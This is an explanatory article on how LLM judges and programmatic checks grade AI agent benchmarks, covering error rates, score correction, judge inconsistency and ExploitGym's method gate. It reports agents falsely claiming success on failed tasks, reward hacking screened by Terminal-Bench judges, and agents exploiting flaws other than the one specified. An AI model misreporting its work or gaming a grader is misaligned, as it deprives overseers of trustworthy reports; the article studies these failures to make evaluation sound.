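# Classifier verdicts as pass-or-fail criteria in AI agent evaluations, and how they distort what is measured

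## What does it mean for a classifier to decide whether an AI agent passed?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell or a code editor. Developers and researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Grading an agent is harder than grading a multiple-choice test, where a program can compare letters, because the agent's output may be a changed customer record, a patched piece of software or a long report. Many benchmarks therefore use a classifier, usually a language model, that reads the record of the attempt and labels it pass or fail. The agent's score is the share of attempts that pass, and companies use these scores to choose between models and, increasingly, to train them.

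### One address change, graded three ways

Suppose a benchmark contains a working copy of an online shop, with an invented customer who has one open order. The customer asks the agent to change the order's delivery address to 14 Mill Lane and confirm the change. The agent finds the order, clicks "edit address", types the new address and clicks "continue". The shop displays a summary page with the new address and one more button, "save changes". Without pressing it, the agent tells the customer that the order will now go to 14 Mill Lane, and stops.

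The recorded sequence of the agent's actions, the tool outputs and any logged reasoning is the trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a study of automated grading for web agents, write it as

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), … , oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser, which consists of a screenshot and two machine-readable versions of the page. Each a is an action, such as a click, and each r is the reasoning the model gave for that action (its chain of thought). Every action produces the next observation, so the sequence ends with the state of the browser when the agent stopped.

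The scorer is the whole procedure that turns this finished run into a score. Its simplest component is a programmatic check, a fixed rule or program that tests the result. In the shop, the check looks up the order in the database after the agent stops and compares the stored address with "14 Mill Lane". It finds the old address and returns a fail. Real checks can be broader. The evaluator in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the final database with a correct final state obtained by replay. On seven tasks it also tests statements in plain language, and a run succeeds only if every applicable test passes.

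A scorer may also contain a judge, a model used as a classifier, whose pass-or-fail label is the verdict. If the judge receives only the instruction and the agent's final message, it will almost certainly pass the shop run, since the message reports exactly what the customer asked for. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, three agent set-ups wrongly reported success in 15.0, 26.8 and 34.2 percent of their failed attempts. The rate of false reports may well differ for web shops, but a judge that received only the agents' reports could not have caught any of these.

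A judge that receives the whole trajectory can see that the agent reached the summary page, left the button unpressed and clicked nothing more. It should therefore fail this run, which matches the database. In some invented variants of the run, small changes break that match.

| What happened | Database check | Judge, final message only | Judge, whole trajectory | Address changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
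| The agent never pressed "save changes" | fail | pass | fail | no |
| The agent saved, and the shop stored "14 Mill Ln" | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| The page displayed "saved", but the server lost the change | fail | pass | pass | no |
| The agent saved, and also bought a paid express-delivery plan | pass | pass | fail | yes, with an unwanted purchase |

The "14 Mill Ln" error comes from a check that compares strings too literally. When the server loses the change, the screenshots are misleading, and a judge that reads only the trajectory cannot detect the failure. An agent judge, which can use tools to inspect the evidence, could reload the order page and find the old address. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agent judges. It also includes a plain judge, which is given the instruction and the trajectory and told to write an analysis followed by the label true or false.

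The express-delivery run is harder to judge, because the check covered only one field, which was correct. Comparing the whole database would have exposed the purchase, but whether the run then counts as a failure depends on what success means. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that most users would forgive a restaurant booking made through a different website from the one they named, but not a warranty they never asked for.

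Most judges also receive less than the whole trajectory, and what they receive varies, so two benchmarks can both report that a model judged the run when the judgments rest on quite different evidence. Rosset and colleagues compare two web judges. The one from the WebVoyager benchmark receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. The other, WebJudge, receives the full list of actions and a selection of screenshots but no final answer, since that answer may be false. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges for smartphone agents, one of which uses only the last screen.

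### Right and wrong verdicts

Comparing a scorer's label with the label that the run deserved gives four possible cells.

| | Scorer labels it a pass | Scorer labels it a fail |
|---|---|---|
| The run did the task legitimately | correct pass | false fail |
| The run failed, or succeeded illegitimately | false pass | correct fail |

A false pass is a failed or illegitimate run that the scorer labels as a pass, and a false fail is a successful run that it labels as a fail. In the shop, the judge given only the final message produced a false pass when the address was not saved, and the database check produced a false fail on "14 Mill Ln". The terms apply to any scorer, whether or not it uses a model. For example, Anthropic describes a programmatic check on the benchmark CORE-Bench that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

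Researchers usually turn the table into rates. The false pass rate (or false positive rate) is the share of runs deserving a fail that the scorer passed. The false fail rate is the share of runs deserving a pass that it failed, and recall is the share of those runs that it passed. Precision is the share of the scorer's passes that were correct. A judge can do well on one of these rates and poorly on another. Among the runs that nearly every judging method got wrong, Wang and colleagues found that one underlying model erred mostly towards false fails and another mostly towards false passes.

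All of these rates need a reference label, which normally comes from people, and people disagree too. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label part of their runs, and the two experts agreed on success in 89.3 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed pairwise in 88.4 percent. So on roughly one run in nine, two people judging the same recording disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. Some of what a study counts as a judge's error is probably disagreement about what the instruction meant.

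### Why benchmarks use judges at all

In the shop, the database check looks like a better test than a judge. It costs little to run, returns the same answer every time, and isn't affected by the agent's prose, so replacing it with a judge would need a reason.

Evaluators use classifiers partly to save labour. Wang and colleagues point out that programs which inspect the final state need separate engineering for every task and are hard to extend to new apps. On a live commercial website, evaluators cannot look into the database at all. Open-ended tasks have no stored right answer. An agent can write a good market survey in many ways, and Anthropic notes that what counts as "comprehensive" differs between a market scan and a scientific report.

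Even a task with a definite goal can have many valid routes and several valid end states. One instruction in the study by Lù and colleagues tells the agent to find a listing for a phone and post an offer under it, and they ask what a fixed rule should do if the agent finds a different but equally valid listing. They found that, against expert labels, the benchmarks' official rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8 percent and a recall of only 55.9 percent, so the checks rejected more than four in ten of the runs that experts considered successful. A judge built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a recall of 83.1 percent and a precision of 69.8 percent, so it rejected fewer successful runs but passed more failed ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judges built on newer models may do better on both measures.

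Some evaluators require an agent to make certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic found such checks too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Its model Opus 4.5 once solved a flight-booking task using a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark recorded a failure, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better result.

Still, how an agent reaches a result sometimes matters, and the final state may not show it. Suppose the people who built the shop left an administrator logged in, and the agent changes the address from the administrator's panel instead of the customer's account. The database now holds the right address, so an outcome verdict, on whether the agent completed the task, would be a pass, but a method verdict, on whether it did so in the intended way, would be a fail. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) observe in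 *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that most benchmarks test only observable outcomes, such as whether the expected files exist or the tests pass. A programmatic check can miss any shortcut that its author did not think of. A judge can at least read an unfamiliar trajectory and compare it with a description of the task's purpose.

### Score, gate or filter

How much a verdict matters depends on where it sits in the scorer. In the plainest arrangement the verdict is the score: the run passes if the judge passes it, as on Online-Mind2Web, a web-agent benchmark whose own judge is WebJudge. A verdict can also be a gate added to a programmatic check, so that

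success = check AND verdict.

In the cybersecurity benchmark *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes only if it retrieves a hidden secret and an agent judge finds that it did so through the intended vulnerability.

A classifier's verdict can also disqualify runs that have already passed. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks. Under its *leaderboard integrity update*, an agent judge checks every passing attempt in a submission for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without accomplishing what the score was meant to measure. Submitters can challenge the judge's claims. Some benchmarks give a disqualified run a baseline score instead of zero. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train a language model to do better on a test, a run that the judge considers cheating receives the untrained model's score. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where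 agents speed up a language model, a flagged run counts as no speed-up.

The arrangement determines which mistakes are possible. When the verdict is the score, the judge can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run, and a confident final message can earn a pass for a task the agent didn't complete. A gate or a filter can only take passes away. If the judge is too lenient, the programmatic check still decides the result, and the run with the unsaved address fails. If the judge is too severe, honest runs lose passes that the check had given them. The main difference between the two is that a gate counts a pass only if the judge approves it, whereas a filter keeps the pass unless the judge finds a problem.

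*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between scoring, which assigns credit, and verification, which provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way consistent with the claim about its ability. A judge performs scoring when its verdict is the score and verification when it is used as a filter, and a benchmark that needs both may end up with two judges.

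### Task validity, outcome validity and Goodhart's law

People read a score as a measure of what an agent can do, and that reading depends on two links. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for benchmark builders, names them task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent completes the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity, the only link the error table covers, means that the scorer gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

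A judge that accepts a false report breaks outcome validity. So does a thin set of software tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. Task validity fails before any grading. If a previous run in the shop has already changed the address and nobody reset the database, an agent that does nothing will pass an accurate check. If the order has already left the warehouse and the shop refuses all changes, the task is impossible, and even the most capable agent will fail it. Zhu and colleagues found a real case in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of the requests are impossible by design, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The scorer counted an empty response as success on these, and an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the tasks, more than an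 agent built on GPT-4o.

Method verdicts in effect try to fix problems with task validity during grading. The administrator's panel should not have been open, so the judge withholds credit from agents that went through it. A verdict cannot fix an infeasible task in this way, because even a capable agent never produces a run that deserves a pass.

Both links can also weaken over time, even if the benchmark doesn't change. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems aim at it. For example, a developer who trains an agent on a judge's verdicts, or chooses between versions of it by their pass rates, rewards whatever the judge passes, including false passes. A score can also be misleading when nobody is aiming at it, as with the agent that gave empty responses, which had no strategy but still scored higher than GPT-4o.

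## How far do a judge's mistakes move a benchmark score?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 100. The judge passes 95 percent of the successes and fails 90 percent of the failures. It therefore passes 95 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, for a total of 185 passes. The benchmark score is 18.5 percent, although the agent's true success rate is 10 percent.

For the general case, let p be the true success rate and q the reported pass rate. Se (sensitivity) is the share of real successes that the judge passes, which is the same thing as recall. Sp (specificity) is the share of real failures that it fails, so 1 − Sp is the false pass rate. Successes make up a share p of all runs, and the judge passes Se of them. Failures make up 1 − p, and the judge passes 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives

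q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

and collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

which is a straight line. An agent that never succeeds still scores 1 − Sp, or 10 percent here, and every further point of true success adds Se + Sp − 1 points to the score, or 0.85 of a point here. An agent with a true rate of 60 percent therefore scores 61 percent, which is almost exactly right. The true gap between the two agents is 50 points, but the reported gap is only 42.5.

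With these error rates, false passes and false fails cancel out when an agent succeeds on two-thirds of the tasks. The reported score is too high for agents below that success rate and too low for agents above it. False passes inflate scores most on hard benchmarks, because most runs there fail and only failed runs can be falsely passed. Precision also differs between the two agents, with 51 percent of the weaker agent's passes correct and 93 percent of the stronger agent's, although the judge has the same error rates on both.

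### Correcting the score

If Se and Sp are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the weaker agent this gives (0.185 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, together with a confidence interval, for scores from language-model judges.

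Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 can magnify errors in q, especially when the divisor is small. A one-point error in q becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the corrected rate when the divisor is 0.85, and ten points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable at such low values.

A judge can appear to detect some faults even when Se + Sp − 1 is zero and its verdicts carry no information. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same input as in the clean runs. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these faults, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. Se + Sp − 1 equals the flag rate on faulty runs minus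 the flag rate on clean runs, so here it was zero.

### What a clean validation record proves

Evaluators have to estimate Se and Sp from runs that people have labelled, and they often have few such runs. If a judge's real false pass rate is e, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n failed runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives a 95 percent upper bound on the false pass rate of about 3/n. With no false passes in 30 failed runs, the bound is about 10 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 runs. The judge in the opening example, which passes one failure in ten, would make no mistakes on ten failed runs about one time in three.

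Only failed runs count towards n for the false pass rate, and only successful runs count for the false fail rate. If an agent succeeds on 10 percent of tasks, 100 labelled runs contain 90 failures and 10 successes. A judge that gets all 100 right could still have a false pass rate as high as about 3 percent and a false fail rate as high as 26 percent. (The second figure is calculated exactly, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for ten runs.)

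*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction, though not to agents. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar, and the study compared its answers with 164 labelled pairs. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a true error rate between about 1 and 9 percent. If the classifier labelled 10 percent of a large set as similar, the corrected figure would be about 10 percent if the error rate were 1 percent, and about 1 percent if it were 9 percent. The study therefore varies Se and Sp as well as the sample of papers when it computes its confidence intervals.

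### When the judge errs more on one agent

According to the study of reviewers, the correction assumes that Se and Sp are constant across everything the classifier labels. For a benchmark, this means the judge must have the same error rates for every agent. If it doesn't, even the ranking of agents can be wrong.

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of the real successes of two agents, A and B. Agent A truly succeeds on 30 percent of tasks, and the judge marks 95 percent of A's failures as failures. Agent B succeeds on 25 percent, but the judge marks only 85 percent of B's failures as failures, perhaps because B describes its unfinished work more convincingly.

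- A scores 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32 percent.
- B scores 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 35 percent.

The worse agent now leads by three points. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates cannot fix this, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both, which preserves their order. Evaluators would need labelled runs from each agent to estimate the judge's error rates separately, which multiplies the amount of labelling.

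### AgentRewardBench

The study of web agents by Lù and colleagues has enough data to test these formulas on real judges. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from four agents, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks. WebArena has working copies of ordinary sites such as a shop and a forum, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and AssistantBench uses the live web. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use business software. Lù and colleagues kept 196 trajectories for development and 1,106 for testing.

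They tested 12 judges, including AER and NNetNav from earlier work. AER reads the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen, as either a screenshot or a caption. NNetNav reads summaries of how the pages changed and gives a rating that becomes a verdict. The other nine are simpler and read the agent's steps and the final page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

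| Scorer | All | AssistantBench | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER, caption | 67.7 / 71.9 | 83.3 / 62.5 | 56.0 / 70.9 | 68.8 / 83.2 | 100.0 / 81.1 | 66.7 / 42.3 |
| AER, screenshot | 67.6 / 71.5 | 83.3 / 62.5 | 61.2 / 79.7 | 67.6 / 84.0 | 96.4 / 73.0 | 59.3 / 30.8 |
| NNetNav | 52.5 / 82.4 | 20.8 / 62.5 | 54.5 / 69.6 | 54.3 / 90.8 | 77.3 / 91.9 | 43.2 / 78.8 |
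| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 68.8 / 81.6 | 87.5 / 87.5 | 61.0 / 77.2 | 69.3 / 89.1 | 85.0 / 91.9 | 66.7 / 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8 / 83.1 | 77.8 / 87.5 | 63.0 / 86.1 | 70.2 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 94.6 | 63.0 / 55.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5 / 86.1 | 80.0 / 100.0 | 57.9 / 83.5 | 63.5 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 86.5 | 49.4 / 76.9 |
| Llama 3.3, tree | 67.7 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 74.7 | 68.2 / 86.6 | 94.3 / 89.2 | 62.7 / 61.5 |
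| Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 64.3 / 89.8 | 72.7 / 100.0 | 59.3 / 88.6 | 63.6 / 94.1 | 87.2 / 91.9 | 60.3 / 78.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 / 76.3 | 71.4 / 62.5 | 64.8 / 74.7 | 69.3 / 89.1 | 85.3 / 78.4 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1 / 80.3 | 77.8 / 87.5 | 60.7 / 82.3 | 69.9 / 89.9 | 93.8 / 81.1 | 59.6 / 53.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5 / 78.3 | 80.0 / 100.0 | 57.4 / 73.4 | 66.9 / 86.6 | 90.3 / 75.7 | 54.8 / 65.4 |
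| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5 / 86.1 | 70.0 / 87.5 | 58.5 / 87.3 | 62.9 / 92.4 | 93.8 / 81.1 | 64.4 / 73.1 |
| Official rule-based checks | 83.8 / 55.9 | 25.0 / 12.5 | 85.2 / 58.2 | 79.0 / 53.8 | 100.0 / 91.9 | 83.3 / 38.5 |

No judge reached 70 percent precision overall, so more than 30 percent of each judge's passes were wrong. No judge was best on every benchmark. The AssistantBench column deserves little weight because the experts found only eight successes there, so judging one of them differently changes recall by 12.5 points.

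Precision also doesn't show how often a judge passes failed runs. The GPT-4o judge that read the accessibility tree has a precision of 63.0 percent on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. The published rates imply that it passed about 20 percent of the failed runs on VisualWebArena but only about 6 percent on WorkArena++. The two precisions match because real successes were rarer on WorkArena++ and the judge missed more of them. Predicting a score on a new benchmark requires Se and Sp, which the study doesn't report directly but which can be calculated from its figures. Over all the test runs, this judge had an Se of about 0.83 and an Sp of about 0.87.

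The study also lists each agent's success rate according to the experts, the same GPT-4o judge and the official checks. The "corrected" column shows the judge's scores after applying the correction formula, using the judge's overall Se and Sp for every agent.

| Agent | Experts | Judge | Judge, corrected | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 16.3 |
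| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 26.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 13.3 |

The judge ranked the agents correctly, but it added 9.4 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score and only half a point to Llama 3.3's. Correcting for the judge's overall error rates brings three agents' scores closer to the experts' but moves Llama 3.3's, which had been nearly right, much further away. On average, the corrected scores are about as far from the experts' as the raw ones. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, but they differed even among these four. Part of the reason may be that Llama 3.3 cannot read images and skipped VisualWebArena, where the judge passed many failures, so the overall false pass rate was too high for it.

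On single benchmarks, the judge sometimes ranked agents in a different order than the experts did. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o at 42.3 percent and Qwen2.5-VL at 33.3, while the judge put them at 50.0 and 52.6. These percentages correspond to 78 runs per agent, so GPT-4o led by seven runs according to the experts but trailed by two according to the judge. The judge also reversed the experts' order for this pair on WorkArena++.

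The judges were much worse at identifying side effects, such as the unwanted express-delivery plan in the shop. The GPT-4o judge caught 91.7 percent of the runs that had them, but only 7.7 percent of its warnings were correct.

### Newer judges

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave 292 of AgentRewardBench's expert-labelled runs to judges built on more recent models. The experts had marked 32 percent of these runs as successful. Each judge returned a probability of success, and the study set the pass threshold at 0.5.

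| Judge | Precision | Recall | False pass rate | Pass rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1 | 65.2 | 7 | 25 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3 | 54.3 | 3 | 19 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 2 | 12 |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's precision and recall. These judges rarely pass a failed run, but they reject so many successful ones that all of them would understate the agents' success rates, whereas the GPT-4o judge of 2025 overstated them. This test doesn't establish that newer judges are too strict in general, because every judge read only text, with the agent's reasoning and the final page cut short, and may have lacked evidence of success. Opus 5.5 gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one about 93 percent of the time, so a lower passing threshold would recover some of the rejected successes but also pass more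 failed runs.

Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges, combining six methods with five models, on 931 smartphone runs. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 percent. Human annotators found that 52.8 percent of the runs had succeeded. The most lenient judge, which used Qwen2.5-VL, passed 98 percent of the successes but also 40 percent of the failures, so it would report a success rate of 71 percent. The strictest, which used GPT-5-mini and saw only the final screen, passed 62 percent of the successes and 7 percent of the failures, so it would report 36 percent. These success rates are 35 points apart, although the two judges' accuracies, 80.1 and 76.4 percent, differ by less than 4 points.

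The choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24. The judges' precision did not predict how well they ranked agents, but their balanced accuracy did. This fits the formula, because balanced accuracy is the average of Se and Sp and so determines Se + Sp − 1, the factor by which a judge shrinks the gaps between agents. The most accurate judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but its estimates of agents' success rates were still off by 6.4 points on average. The 24 entries were probably easier to rank than those on a typical leaderboard, because they were pairs of a model and a benchmark, with true success rates from 14 to 89 percent.

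Zunic's *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* reports a similar spread for web agents. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, which sells a service for running browser agents, and the undated post describes the company's own tests. Eleven judges graded the same 104 finished runs. The strictest judge passed 62.5 percent of them and the most lenient passed 83.7 percent. At least two judges disagreed on 47 of the runs.

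### One judge, asked twice

So far each judge has given one verdict per run. The same judge can also contradict itself, even with the randomness of its output set to the minimum. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, on identical inputs. It was unanimous on 40 of the prompts. On average 6.4 percent of the verdicts flipped, but the same chatbot won overall in all ten rounds. Other tests found more disagreement:

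- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) put 82 judgments to one model twice, and the two answers matched on 71.
- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgment three times in a row in only 61.3 percent of cases on a chat benchmark.
- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 votes on average before a majority matched the verdict of 50 votes with 95 percent probability.

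All of these tests used text answers rather than agent runs, so the rates may not carry over.

The effect on a score depends on how many runs are borderline. If 20 of 100 finished runs are coin flips for the judge, the score varies between gradings with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents three points apart, but it is small compared with the errors in the earlier tables. Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces this random error but doesn't correct runs that the judge gets wrong every time.

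Zunic also graded the same runs four times with one judge, changing only a setting that should not have mattered, and the pass rates differed by 20 points. Independent coin flips, the post's model of borderline runs, would hardly produce a spread that large. Even if all 47 disputed runs had been coin flips, the standard deviation would have been about 3 points. More likely, the setting shifted the judge's standard, so many borderline verdicts changed in the same direction. Repeating the judgment with the setting fixed would not have revealed this shift.

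### Programmatic checks have error rates too

The formula applies to any pass-or-fail scorer. In Lù and colleagues' study, the official rule-based checks had an Sp of about 0.96 but an Se of only 0.56. The checks passed 17.8 percent of the test runs, while the experts passed 26.7 percent and the GPT-4o judge passed 31.7 percent. Like the shop's check that rejected "14 Mill Ln", these rules sometimes failed a correct answer because of its wording.

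Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is about 0.52 for the rules and 0.70 for the judge. If error rates were constant across agents, the rules would therefore shrink the differences between agents more than the judge would. The rules' errors were also uneven, and they ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o overall, contrary to the experts' ranking. The judge was better for comparing agents here, even though a pass from the rules was more likely to be correct.

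Software tests have the same weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, an agent writes a code change without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI's summary describes these as flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

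In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that were missing from the description. One set of tests imported a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features outside the description. In one case, the original code change had fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the problem described only one. Another 5.1 percent had other faults. Experts had already cleaned this benchmark in 2024, when three of them independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove faults of this kind.

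The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit chose problems that models often fail, and tests that reject correct solutions are more common among those. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, 16 percent of the full 500, and the problems that o3 solved reliably may contain few more. Even so, an agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

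Some agents did pass such problems, for a reason that has little to do with skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's chain of thought included information about it from the project's release notes. A model trained on the original fixes will therefore have fewer false fails than an equally capable model that was not, and will rank higher on the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later ran a similar audit on it after the pass rate of leading models on its public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

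## What does a score measure once a judge also rules on the method?

Every calculation so far assumed that each run had one correct label, which is usually true when the task is to change an address. Once a judge also rules on the method, someone has to decide which ways of succeeding count, and that decision can change a score more than the judge's mistakes do. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark from May 2026 that uses an agent judge as a gate, is a useful case because it reports the counts both before and after the judge's verdicts.

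### A secret, then a verdict on how the agent got it

The benchmark contains 898 tasks, each about one real software flaw that developers have since fixed. The flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 (which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, though triggering it often only crashes the program. The agent has two hours to use the flaw to take control of the program, and proves it has done so by reading a secret value it could not otherwise read.

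The scorer first tests whether the agent obtained the secret. If it did, the run goes to an agent judge, which receives the trajectory, the agent's attack files, the triggering input and the description of the flaw. The judge decides whether the attack used the specified flaw. A run counts as a success only if it passes both stages.

The prompt told agents that the attack had to rely on the given flaw, and that triggering the flaw and then getting in some other way would not count. This comes from an extract of the prompt that the designers sent to the blogger who wrote *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*.

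| Model | Obtained the secret | Also passed the judge | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The judge rejected 206 of the 575 runs that obtained the secret, or more than a third. Its verdicts widened the lead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 16 tasks to 37, or from 8 to 31 percent. At the bottom of the table, GLM-5.1 obtained more secrets than Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes after the verdicts.

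The designers read some of the rejected runs. Usually the agent had found a nearby, more powerful flaw while studying the specified one and switched to it. Less often, it had concluded that the specified flaw could not give it control and looked for an entirely different way in.

### Could the judge's errors explain the larger lead?

The designers used two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, each inside its developer's own coding agent. To validate the judges, two of the designers independently labelled 59 runs in which the agent had obtained the secret, then settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that both had marked as unsure. The agent had used the specified flaw in 30 of the remaining 58 runs but not in the other 28.

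The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label on all 58 runs. The Opus 4.6 judge matched it on 56, and both of its errors were false passes. These are good results, but only 28 of the runs deserved a fail. By the 3/n bound from the previous section, a judge with no errors on those 28 could still have a false pass rate of up to about 10 percent. The Opus 4.6 judge made two errors, which is a false pass rate of 7 percent in the sample and gives an upper bound of about 21 percent.

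Both judges scored all 313 runs in which the five models other than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 obtained the secret. They agreed on 294 (93.9 percent). The designers accepted the verdict where the judges agreed and sent the other 19 runs to people. A run can falsely pass only if both judges make the same mistake or a human reviewer makes one, so GPT-5.5's 120 successes are fairly trustworthy.

Anthropic ran the experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 was the only judge for those runs. The leading model's count therefore depends on the judge with two known false passes, and no second judge checked for others. Opus 4.6 was also grading either itself or another model from the same developer. Fifty-eight labelled runs are far too few to show whether a judge is more lenient towards its own developer's models.

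The correction formula implies that if the Opus 4.6 judge never rejects a legitimate run and passes 7 percent of the others, about 152 of Mythos Preview's 226 runs really used the specified flaw, instead of 157. If the judge passes 21 percent of the others, the upper bound, the figure is about 139. Mythos Preview stays ahead of GPT-5.5 in both cases, so their order is probably right. But at the upper bound its lead is 19, close to the 16 that separated them before any verdicts, so most of the growth in the lead would come from the judging and not the agents. The comparison was also not perfectly even, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not have.

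### Two counts for two abilities

Test designers call the quality that a test is meant to measure its construct. The figures 226 and 157 could both be accurate because they measure different constructs. Mythos Preview could take control of 226 programs in two hours, and it took control of 157 through a particular flaw it had been told to use. Whether the 69 rejected runs are correct fails or false fails depends on which of these the reader wants to know.

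ExploitGym gives several reasons for making the narrower count its main result. Real programs contain many flaws, and some may be much easier to exploit than the one in the task, so an agent could get credit for a hard problem by solving an easy one. The benchmark also uses old versions of software, and a model may have learned about their other flaws in training. Specifying the flaw in advance gives every agent the same problem. The narrower count also suits defenders, who need to judge how severe a newly reported flaw is before deciding how urgently to repair it.

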